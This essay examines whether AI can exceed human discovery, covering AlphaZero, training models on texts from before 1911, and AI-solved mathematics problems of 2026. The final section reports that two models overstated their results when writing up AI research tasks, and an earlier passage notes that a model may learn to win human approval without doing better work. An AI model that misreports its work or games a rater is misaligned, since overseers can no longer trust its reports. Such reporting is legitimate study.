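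Together the four players went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the sample was so small and no comparison group studied other positions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of the players, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

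AlphaZero seems to have found ideas that human players had not used, which counts against the claim that programs can't go beyond what people have already thought. But grandmasters in the experiment could learn at least some of these ideas, so those ideas were not beyond what people could ever think.

### Why games are a favourable case

Games suit learning by trial and error unusually well. A program can apply the rules to determine who won, with very little computation and no errors. Self-play also provides a useful signal at every level of skill, because the opponent is always equally strong. Even when two beginners play at random, one sometimes wins, and the model can learn from the difference between the winner's moves and the loser's. A language model facing a problem far beyond its ability may fail on every attempt, which leaves it with no successes to learn from.

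A language model also has far more options at each step, picking each token from tens of thousands, while a chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves. With so few moves to choose from, AlphaZero could learn without human games, so they didn't limit its search. Yue and colleagues argue that learning from scratch is nearly impossible in a space as large as a language model's, so developers start from a model trained on human text. That model produces sensible attempts often enough to earn rewards, but it also keeps the search close to familiar reasoning, because most departures from it produce nonsense. Yue and colleagues suggest better ways of exploring and longer interaction with an environment that lets the model revise its attempts.

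Open-ended work also lacks a dependable verifier, since no program can determine whether a new theory is deep or a novel is good. Developers can train a second model to predict human ratings, but the standard is then human approval, which a model may learn to win without doing better work. Experiments provide a test that doesn't depend on human opinion, but a laboratory can't run millions of them overnight, as a computer can with games of chess. In formal mathematics, a proof checker is as strict as the rules of chess, so a model can practise against it without human examples of the proof. But the checker tests only whether a proof is valid, so a person or another system has to decide which statements are worth proving.

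## Could a model trained only on old texts have found relativity?

Physicists already know which past theories were important, so researchers can train a model only on text written before a chosen date and test whether it reaches a later discovery. A success would refute one reading of the strong argument, because the model would have had an idea that nobody in its corpus had had. It wouldn't show that the model had gone beyond the human cognitive envelope, since a person made the same discovery.

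The usual example is Albert Einstein's theory of relativity. Vishal Misra claims that a model trained on pre-1915 physics would never derive it, because Einstein had to replace the accepted picture of space and time, and in Misra's view models only work within such a picture. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it rediscovers general relativity, which he considers a test of general AI. This account of his proposal comes from *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*.

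### Why Zahavy expects failure

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a detailed case for Misra's side in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a few weeks before Hassabis spoke. The paper starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished and illustrated with a bag of beans. In deduction, if all the beans in the bag are white and these beans come from the bag, they must be white. In induction, if these beans come from the bag and are white, perhaps all the beans in it are white. Abduction is a guess at what would explain the facts. If all the beans in the bag are white and there are white beans on the table, perhaps they came from the bag. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule as abduction, if the rule explains something surprising.

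Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction, because training finds patterns in data, and are quickly learning deduction, as their proofs show. He argues that neither kind of reasoning would have led to general relativity.

Induction had too little to work on. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and the one known discrepancy was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun creeps forward slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives the extra movement per orbit as

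$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}\approx5\times10^{-7}\ \text{radians},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun, $G$ the gravitational constant, $c$ the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ describe the size and elongation of the orbit. That is about 8 parts in 100 million of a full turn, and it adds up to 43 arcseconds, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, in a century. Astronomers put it down to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A program that looks for errors to reduce would have found almost none, and Zahavy thinks it would have added a planet too, since that is a far simpler repair than a new geometry.

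General relativity needed new premises, which deduction alone doesn't provide. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions. It might also notice by itself that James Clerk Maxwell's theory of light conflicts with Newton's idea of time, much as it finds a bug in a program. But he says it couldn't come up with the assumptions.

The most important of these was the equivalence principle. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they do on earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy calls this a jump from experience to axioms, and argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of it because they have words without the physical experience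 behind them.

His remedy is a world model, a simulated environment in which a program can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable and watching what happens. By contrast, he thinks programs that only generate video show an apple falling because unsupported things usually fall in their training videos.

### Does "structurally incapable" follow?

Even if Zahavy is right that relativity took abduction, it doesn't follow that a language model can't do abduction. Training sets a network's weights by induction, but the trained network can then make other kinds of inference, including deduction, as Zahavy accepts. Human text is also full of abduction, because doctors write down how they got from symptoms to a disease, and mechanics how they got from a noise to a worn bearing. Training a model to predict such texts rewards it for making the same guesses.

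Zahavy says that the ARC-AGI grid puzzles require an abductive leap, because two to five examples are too few for statistics. Newer models have improved a lot on those puzzles. His claim can therefore cover only what he calls manipulative abduction, which requires simulating a physical experience, not just thinking up an explanation.

For this narrower claim he relies heavily on Einstein's recollection that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. That is good evidence of how Einstein got there, but there may be other ways. One runs entirely through symbols. Let $m_i$ be an object's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and $m_g$ its gravitational mass, which gravity pulls on. Inside a rocket with acceleration $a$, a dropped object at height $x$ obeys the first of these equations, and on the ground, where gravity has strength $g$, it obeys the second:

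$$m_i\,\ddot x=-m_i\,a\qquad\qquad m_i\,\ddot x=-m_g\,g$$

If the two masses are equal and $a=g$, the equations are identical. Physicists knew both equations, and by the time Einstein wrote they had confirmed that the masses are equal to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory gave no reason for this. A reader who has never stood in a lift could notice the equality and ask whether it is a coincidence. This step is easy with hindsight, but generations of physicists saw the same equations without drawing Einstein's conclusion. It therefore looks difficult, but Zahavy's argument requires it to be impossible without a body.

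The missing error signal is a better objection to a system that learns physics by fitting orbits, like the transformer that predicted planetary orbits without finding Newton's law, than to a language model. A language model is trained on what physicists wrote. Around 1900 they wrote a great deal about their failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, and about their increasingly complicated repairs to the theory. Those discussions are in the corpus however small the numerical errors in Newton's theory were.

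Zahavy's own argument also counts against the proposed remedy. A simulator trained on ordinary scenes would show the apple dropping in the accelerating box, but it would have learned this from examples, as the video generators did. Somebody would still have to infer from the falling apple that acceleration and gravity are the same. Zahavy reports no experiment in which a program with a world model makes this inference and one without a world model fails. He gives good reasons to expect the inference to be hard for a language model, but they fall well short of establishing a structural barrier.

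### What each cutoff gives away

Relativity is two theories, and Einstein took ten years to get from the first to the second, though people who discuss this test often treat them as one discovery. Under special relativity (1905), the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone who moves at a constant velocity. In general relativity (1915), Einstein extended this to acceleration and explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. How much a model would have to discover depends heavily on the cutoff date of its training texts.

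| Cutoff | Already in print | Still to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Maxwell's equations, the failure to detect the ether, Mercury's anomaly | light quanta, both theories of relativity |
| Early 1905 | Max Planck's quantum formula, Hendrik Lorentz's equations for moving bodies | light quanta, both theories of relativity |
| 1911 | special relativity, the equivalence principle | gravity as curvature, the final equations |
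| Early 1915 | a 1913 draft of general relativity | the final equations |

Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907. With Hassabis's cutoff of 1911, a corpus that included the German physics journals would therefore contain the very jump that Zahavy thinks a language model can't make. The work left to do would be what Einstein did between 1912 and 1915, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. It ended in the field equations

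$$R_{ik}-\tfrac12\,g_{ik}R=-\kappa T_{ik},$$

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side describes matter and energy. Zahavy regards much of this period as a mechanical search for the right mathematics. In 1913 Grossmann had a quantity very close to the left side, but he wrongly concluded that it didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity, and the two men dropped it for two years.

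The same model could refute both Misra's and Zahavy's claims, or different models could. A model that completed general relativity from texts ending in early 1915 would refute Misra's claim but not Zahavy's. To test Zahavy's claim, the cutoff has to fall before the end of 1907.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried the earliest of these dates. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis, with about 3.3 billion parameters, only on text from before 1900, hoping to get quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity from it. According to Zhang, he described to it physical effects already observable at the time, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the thought experiment with the lift.

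The model occasionally gave interesting answers. When asked about the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which sounds like the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905, but nothing further came of it. In most cases the model failed, producing plausible-sounding physics that echoed the old books but showed no understanding of how the effects are related.

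The remark about pulses is less surprising when set beside the physics of the time. Newton had thought of light as particles, and in 1897 George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether. A model could have put the sentence together from such material. What made Einstein's idea new was an equation for the energy of the electrons,

$$K_{\max}=h\nu-W,$$

in which $\nu$ is the frequency of the light, $h$ is Planck's constant and $W$ is the energy it takes to free an electron from the metal. It predicts that light below a certain frequency frees no electrons however bright it is, while light above that frequency frees some however dim it is. If the model had said that, or anything that implied it, the case for a rediscovery would be much stronger. It also matters how many answers Hla read before he found this one, because a good sentence is worth less if it is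 the best of a thousand.

The prompts make both success and failure harder to interpret. A prompt about the photoelectric effect already picks out a fruitful problem from all those a physicist in 1900 might have worked on. If it added that brighter light doesn't make the electrons any faster, it would also reveal a result that Philipp Lenard published only in 1902. The hint for general relativity was bigger still, because the lift thought experiment is itself the abductive step. The model still failed, but at working out the consequences, which Zahavy thinks a good modern model could do, so its failure is little evidence about abduction.

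It was also very small. *GPT-1905*, a page Hla published under the username mhla, describes a sibling model with a slightly later cutoff and lists 3.29 billion parameters and about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this rule, training the sibling took about $8\times10^{20}$ operations, about 1/400 as many as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training text. The sibling can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity wouldn't fit. Much of the physics that led to relativity also appeared in German and French journals, which a collection of English books and newspapers mostly leaves out.

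### Talkie-1930

Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a corpus of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They mention Hassabis's question as an inspiration, but Talkie can't be used to answer it, because by 1930 newspapers had already covered relativity. They suggest later discoveries for it to attempt, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the patents for a helicopter (1935) and for xerography (1942), the process behind photocopiers. They report no attempt at any of these.

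Researchers have tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text can write programs in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades later. Each prompt contained a few example programs, and the models had 100 tries at each problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though results improved slowly as the models got larger. All the correct programs were either one-liners or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus.

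Changing one character is a much smaller achievement than discovering relativity, but the training corpus contained no Python, so the model had to pick up the language from the prompt and combine it with something it had learned in training about reversing a procedure. Misra's cricket experiment had shown much the same with GPT-3, except that GPT-3 had been trained on plenty of other computer languages.

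Talkie can also reproduce facts from after its training cutoff. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang adds that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. The team used a program to filter the corpus for anachronistic phrases, but modern text can still get in through misdated documents or through recent introductions and footnotes in old books. The best modern software for reading scanned pages also sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

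Older scanning software avoids that but makes many mistakes. In the team's experiments, training on its raw output was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had typed out, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. To turn the text predictor into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette books, letter-writing manuals and similar books, but they later used one current Claude model to judge Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the smaller version wrote in listicles.

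Scale will help only up to a point. By the rule of thumb above, Talkie took about $2\times10^{22}$ operations to train, roughly a fifteenth of GPT-3's total. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Nobody expected that model to produce new physics. A cutoff of 1911 or 1900 would leave even less text.

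### Why not use a modern model?

The models with the best chance of deriving relativity were all trained on texts that describe it. They are good at physics. In 2026 the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague at Google DeepMind collected 50 unpublished problems that would take an expert about a day each, and gave them to AI agents from five companies. OpenAI's Astra scored 49, according to *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Chang, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article. Several times, when Astra's answer differed from the expected one, the experts checked and found mistakes in their own calculations.

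Telling a model trained on modern texts to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, particularly knowledge connected to the question only through cause and effect. A model that already knows the answer can steer towards it without mentioning anything modern.

Disguising the physics isn't enough either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival accounts of the same findings reinterpreted them. The experiment used three historical cases and two invented ones, with 12 trials per case.

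| Case | Names given | Names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All trials | 87% | 48% |

With the names removed, the model did no better overall than the 50% expected from guessing, but it still recognised relativity every time, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. The experiment is small, and the model is far weaker than the best of 2026. But it shows that a model can seem to grasp a scientific revolution when it has only recognised one, and that relativity is a particularly bad test for a model trained on modern physics.

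### Most physicists missed it too

Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein did. For an observer moving at speed $v$, the theory replaces the time $t$ of an event at position $x$ with

$$t'=\frac{t-vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}.$$

At 60% of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a moving clock advances eight seconds while ten pass for us. Zahavy recounts that Poincaré took $t'$ to be a fictitious time, useful for calculation, and that Einstein declared it to be time "plain and simple". Poincaré was one of the best mathematicians alive, and he already had the formula. If a model trained on the same literature went no further than he did, that would hardly show that language models are less inventive than people.

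A few failed attempts would be almost no evidence that a model couldn't find relativity. Suppose a model were as good as a strong physicist of the time, and such a physicist had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The model would need about 3,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone would also have to recognise the right answer among the 3,000.

### What a fair test would need

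*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), published in a computing magazine, proposes a version of the test that deals with some of these problems. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and keeps it secret from the developers, so that they can't prepare the model for one famous case. The system then gets a collection of everything known before the discovery, with all later knowledge carefully removed, and may consult it during the test.

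The organisers would have to check both the corpus and the model for leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test that asks a model about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025 and counts any correct answer about an event after the cutoff as a leak. Another method is to measure a model's surprisal, or how improbable it rates a text, on descriptions of events from different years. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 newspaper summaries, and Talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, most of all for those in the 1950s and 1960s. Such a rise doesn't by itself show a clean cutoff, because *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of models trained on classical Chinese, found that surprisal also rose for later years in models whose training text continued past the cutoff, including one trained on a collection containing part of the test material.

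A model with a 1911 cutoff should be tested on other results besides relativity, including some that several people reached soon afterwards or that took a competent physicist a few months. If it finds none of these, its failure at relativity only confirms that it is weak at physics. If it finds most of them but never the ones that required new concepts, Misra and Zahavy would have real support. Running each problem with and without hints, such as the lift thought experiment, would show which part of the work the model can't do.

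Scoring is hard because a reasonable theory can be wrong. Marcela Carena, who heads the Perimeter Institute for physics in Canada, told the New York Times that a theory can be perfectly consistent without describing nature correctly. Gunnar Nordström published a consistent theory of gravity in 1913, but it got Mercury's orbit wrong and predicted that gravity wouldn't bend starlight. A model that produced this theory from texts available in 1911 would have done highly original work, but a judge looking for Einstein's equations would mark it as a failure.

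A numerical prediction that isn't already in the corpus would help distinguish a real derivation from prose that only sounds like physics. Mercury's unexplained perihelion shift of 43 arcseconds per century isn't enough by itself, because astronomers had already published it and a model could adjust a theory to fit. The bending of starlight at the edge of the sun is a better test. Einstein calculated 0.83 arcseconds in 1911, and the finished theory gives about 1.7. If a model with a 1911 cutoff reached the second figure and could show how, that would be very strong evidence of a real derivation, provided the leak tests found no later text in its training data.

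## What do the AI discoveries of 2026 show about going beyond human work?

In one respect an open mathematical problem is a cleaner test than relativity. No text contains the answer, so a model that solves the problem can't be remembering the solution. A proof checker can also confirm the proof without a panel of judges.

Many such solutions came in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

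The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an internal model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly 9% of them. For 42% of the 372, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive chat service, very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars' worth. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results.

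On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. He announced it in four pages and published a formal proof of 17 million lines the same day (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

So models have produced ideas that nobody had written down, but for most of the results it is hard to tell how new those ideas are. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had understood more than a few of the proofs. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of them. A result from May has a much better documented history.

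### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a large square grid with spacing 1, nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about $2n$ pairs. Nearly every point also has 16 neighbours at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because $65=1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2$, so shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ gives about $8n$ pairs at distance 1. With $1{,}105=5\times13\times17$ in place of 65, nearly every point has 32 such neighbours.

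Longer distances need a larger grid, however, and Erdős's best grids have only about

$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

unit distances, for some constant $c$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement of points, and most experts believed him, though the best upper limit anyone has proved is about $n^{4/3}$.

An internal OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the model's proof that, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances.

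The model started from the fact that a grid point $(a,b)$ can stand for the complex number $a+bi$. Algebraists have many richer number systems, called number fields, and in some of them each number has $f$ different positions in the plane. In the fields the model chose, a number that is one unit from the origin in one of these positions is one unit away in all of them. As $f$ grows, the number of points in a suitable region grows roughly like $A^f$, and the number of unit steps from a typical point like $B^f$, where $A$ and $B$ stay fixed. There are then about $(AB)^f$ pairs, and the exponent is

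$$\frac{\log (AB)^f}{\log A^f}=1+\frac{\log B}{\log A}.$$

Because $f$ cancels, the exponent's excess over 1 doesn't shrink. If $A$ were a million and $B$ were 10, the exponent would be 7/6. The actual values give a far smaller excess, about $6\times10^{-38}$ in one explicit version of the proof, but that still disproves the conjecture.

Most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. A 1960s theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives suitable fields with arbitrarily large $f$. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to find one number of the required kind, whereas this proof needs many. Other mathematicians had used the same towers of fields to design codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues identify one new ingredient, letting $f$ grow without limit.

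Will Sawin, one of those colleagues, explains that people missed it because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger regions of it. Every field then gives exactly Erdős's bound, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields.

### How much of it was new?

The nine mathematicians who wrote these remarks emphasise different things. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of the old one. He thinks a human would have needed four unlikely things at once to discover it: to spend serious time on the problem, to try to disprove what Erdős believed, to persist with number fields, and to know enough of the relevant theory. Arul Shankar concludes that models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas", although he finds the proof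 very human.

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using number fields with bounded $f$. He thought of letting $f$ grow, but found it a frightening prospect that often doesn't work out. He warns against calling a finished proof obvious. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if a team with the right expertise had been asked a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found it in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had a reason to assemble that team.

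Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure such differences. He takes the difficulty of a proof to be the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. An expert can do without a hint of $k$ bits by trying all $2^k$ possibilities, so a refined version of the measure is

$$2^k+t,$$

where $t$ is the time the expert needs once the hints are there. For the unit distance problem the first hint is to look for a counterexample, the next is to generalise the known construction, and a third, which Sawin proposed, is to use fields of increasing degree (larger $f$) but primes of bounded size.

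The first hint, that the conjecture was false, gave more than one bit of information because it went against what people believed. If experts thought the conjecture had a 5% chance of being false, learning that it was false would give them $-\log_2 0.05$, or about 4.3 bits. Even so, Gowers guesses that the whole series of hints is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which settled a related problem of Erdős, would need a much longer series because it brought in several surprising ideas.

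He admits he is speculating, and hints tend to look shorter once we know the answer. But the measure makes "close to existing work" more precise than a hull does, because it depends on what experts already know how to do rather than on the embedding that determines where a text falls relative to the hull.

### Answers that most experts did not expect

A model that repeated the most common view in its corpus would have said that Erdős was right, and it would probably have been wrong about matrix multiplication too. The school method for multiplying two $n\times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two $2\times2$ tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method repeatedly lowers the exponent to $\log_2 7\approx2.81$. By 2026 the exponent had fallen to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to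 be 2.

OpenAI's models found that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For $n=10{,}000$, and ignoring constant factors, that lowers the number of steps from about 3 billion to 1 billion. OpenAI published the faster method in October and, in November, a proof that no method can beat it. The proof covers even methods that nobody has thought of, so surveying or combining the known algorithms could not have established it.

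Aaronson gives another example from the October release. In 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation on its quantum bits efficiently if it could consult a suitable classical oracle, a source of answers to yes-or-no questions. The model proved that it can, though most researchers had expected the opposite.

A majority vote among experts could not have given these answers, so a mixture of authors is a poor description of how these systems do mathematics. The systems could check their reasoning against logic as well as opinion, and training with verifiers probably helped them learn to do this.

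The invariant subspace problem is different, because earlier results gave a clue to where a counterexample might be. An operator turns each vector in a space into another vector in that space, and a smaller space within it is invariant if the operator keeps the smaller space's vectors inside it. For example, one operator moves every entry of an infinite list one place along and puts a zero in front. It turns any list that starts with zero into another list that starts with zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics, has an invariant subspace besides the trivial ones. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators with no such subspace on other kinds of space by the 1980s, but the question stayed open for Hilbert spaces.

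In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample that an internal model had found. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, also reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. A complete proof is itself a series of hints, so by Gowers's measure a five-page proof can be only so difficult for an expert with the right background. Specialists still missed it for decades, either because few of them looked in that direction or because a short argument can depend on a very surprising step.

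The October results also vary in how much they depend on earlier work. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver of that region. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is a form of recombination. But the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

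Two of the solutions in the release use a trick of Roman Sauer's, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer says the two problems could not be further apart, and he calls both solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is, for now, the best candidate for something more than a new arrangement of known parts. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations than the known ones are hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on it for much of her career, told Aaronson that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that specialists had been using. She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. Her reaction on the first night is early evidence,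 and a closer reading may show that the code derives from earlier ones.

### Where did the Navier–Stokes idea come from?

The origin of an idea can be hard to trace even when everyone involved can still be asked about it. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Live Science reports both sides in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asks what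 should count as an AI discovery when so much human research came first.

The proof alone can't show whether the model derived it from earlier work. Jeremy Howard cited an odd design choice shared by Claude's compiler and LLVM as evidence that the compiler descended from LLVM. A correct proof seldom contains such a distinctive choice, because two people who independently apply the same method correctly may well write the same thing.

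A rumour could also have helped even if no one had seen any of the work. If there were 64 plausible approaches to the problem, hearing which one looked promising would give six bits of information and save most of the search. But 10,000 agents could also try all 64, so finding the right one doesn't prove that anyone passed on a hint.

The day after the announcement, Willison (2026) quoted the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now trigger a massive AI effort. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. If they do, it will be even harder to trace where later results came from. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, for a fluid with no outside force.

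### Is recombination a limit?

In March, Howard relayed the view that AI solutions to Erdős problems mixed closely related results, which fairly described the solutions known by then. Bloom calls those problems much easier than the unit distance problem. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he had hoped from the start that modern techniques unknown to Erdős could clear up many of the obscure questions on his list. A model that has learned all the techniques is well placed to do that. The unit distance proof fits Howard's description less well because its parts, though published, came from a branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem knew well.

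Anyone who also calls the later results recombination has to explain how human discovery differs. People often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did with calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did with natural selection. A simple explanation is that each discovery needs several earlier ideas and becomes much easier once the last of them is available.

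Suppose a discovery needs five ideas, and each of 1,000 researchers has a 1% chance per year of supplying any given missing one. If two are missing, each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of supplying both, so we would expect one discovery every ten years. If only one is missing, we would expect ten discoveries a year, even though the researchers are no cleverer than before.

Different people can make the same discovery at about the same time, even when it is transformational in Margaret Boden's sense. Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently published non-Euclidean geometry within a few years of each other, around 1830.

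Models now also duplicate each other's discoveries. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem without internet access. The system carried partial results and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds and arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution. The people who ran it already knew that the conjecture was false, and their choice of problem was a hint. Still, a second model reaching the same design suggests that the ideas needed for it already existed and were ready to be combined.

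This argument explains why the last step is often easy, but somebody had to supply the earlier ideas, and some of those were new definitions or observations of the world. If models could only take the last step, they would eventually run out of earlier ideas to build on. Some of the October 2026 papers already build on others in the same release, which weakens that worry but doesn't remove it. For example, the proof that no algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the release. It also avoids having to define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula, the step that had blocked people for decades.

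### Counterexamples and proofs

Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas he thought a proof of the conjecture would need a major new idea. If models succeeded only with counterexamples, critics could attribute all their successes to trying many possibilities.

Gowers (2026) returned to the question in August with *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, after OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had announced another group of results. He observes that models can also find proofs of difficult statements, but that nearly all of the most famous problems they had solved by then were settled by counterexamples. He names four of these, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures.

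He also shows that "counterexample" is harder to define than it seems. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This means that some number $N$ has no exceptions beyond it, so $N$ is formally a counterexample to the claim that there are exceptions beyond every number. But everyone calls the result a theorem, because the hard part was proving it for all the odd numbers larger than $N$.

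Later figures don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. In the October release, 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. These figures don't contradict Gowers, who was describing a handful of very famous problems and expected his account to become outdated quickly. Since then, models have also proved famous statements that people believed to be true, such as the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

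Gowers argued in August that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. That flood came two months later, but all the results answer questions that people had already posed, so they don't show that models are now better at every aspect.

### Research without an answer key

Models have done much worse on tasks where nobody has specified exactly what counts as success. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to improve how AI models are trained, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. It reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated what they had done when they wrote up their work. Two newer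 models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

Fifteen per cent of the gain is still an improvement, and the comparison is demanding because Epoch AI compared the models with a method that had worked, which people had presumably found among many that hadn't. We can't tell how far behind the models are without knowing how often a human team with the same budget comes up with something as good.

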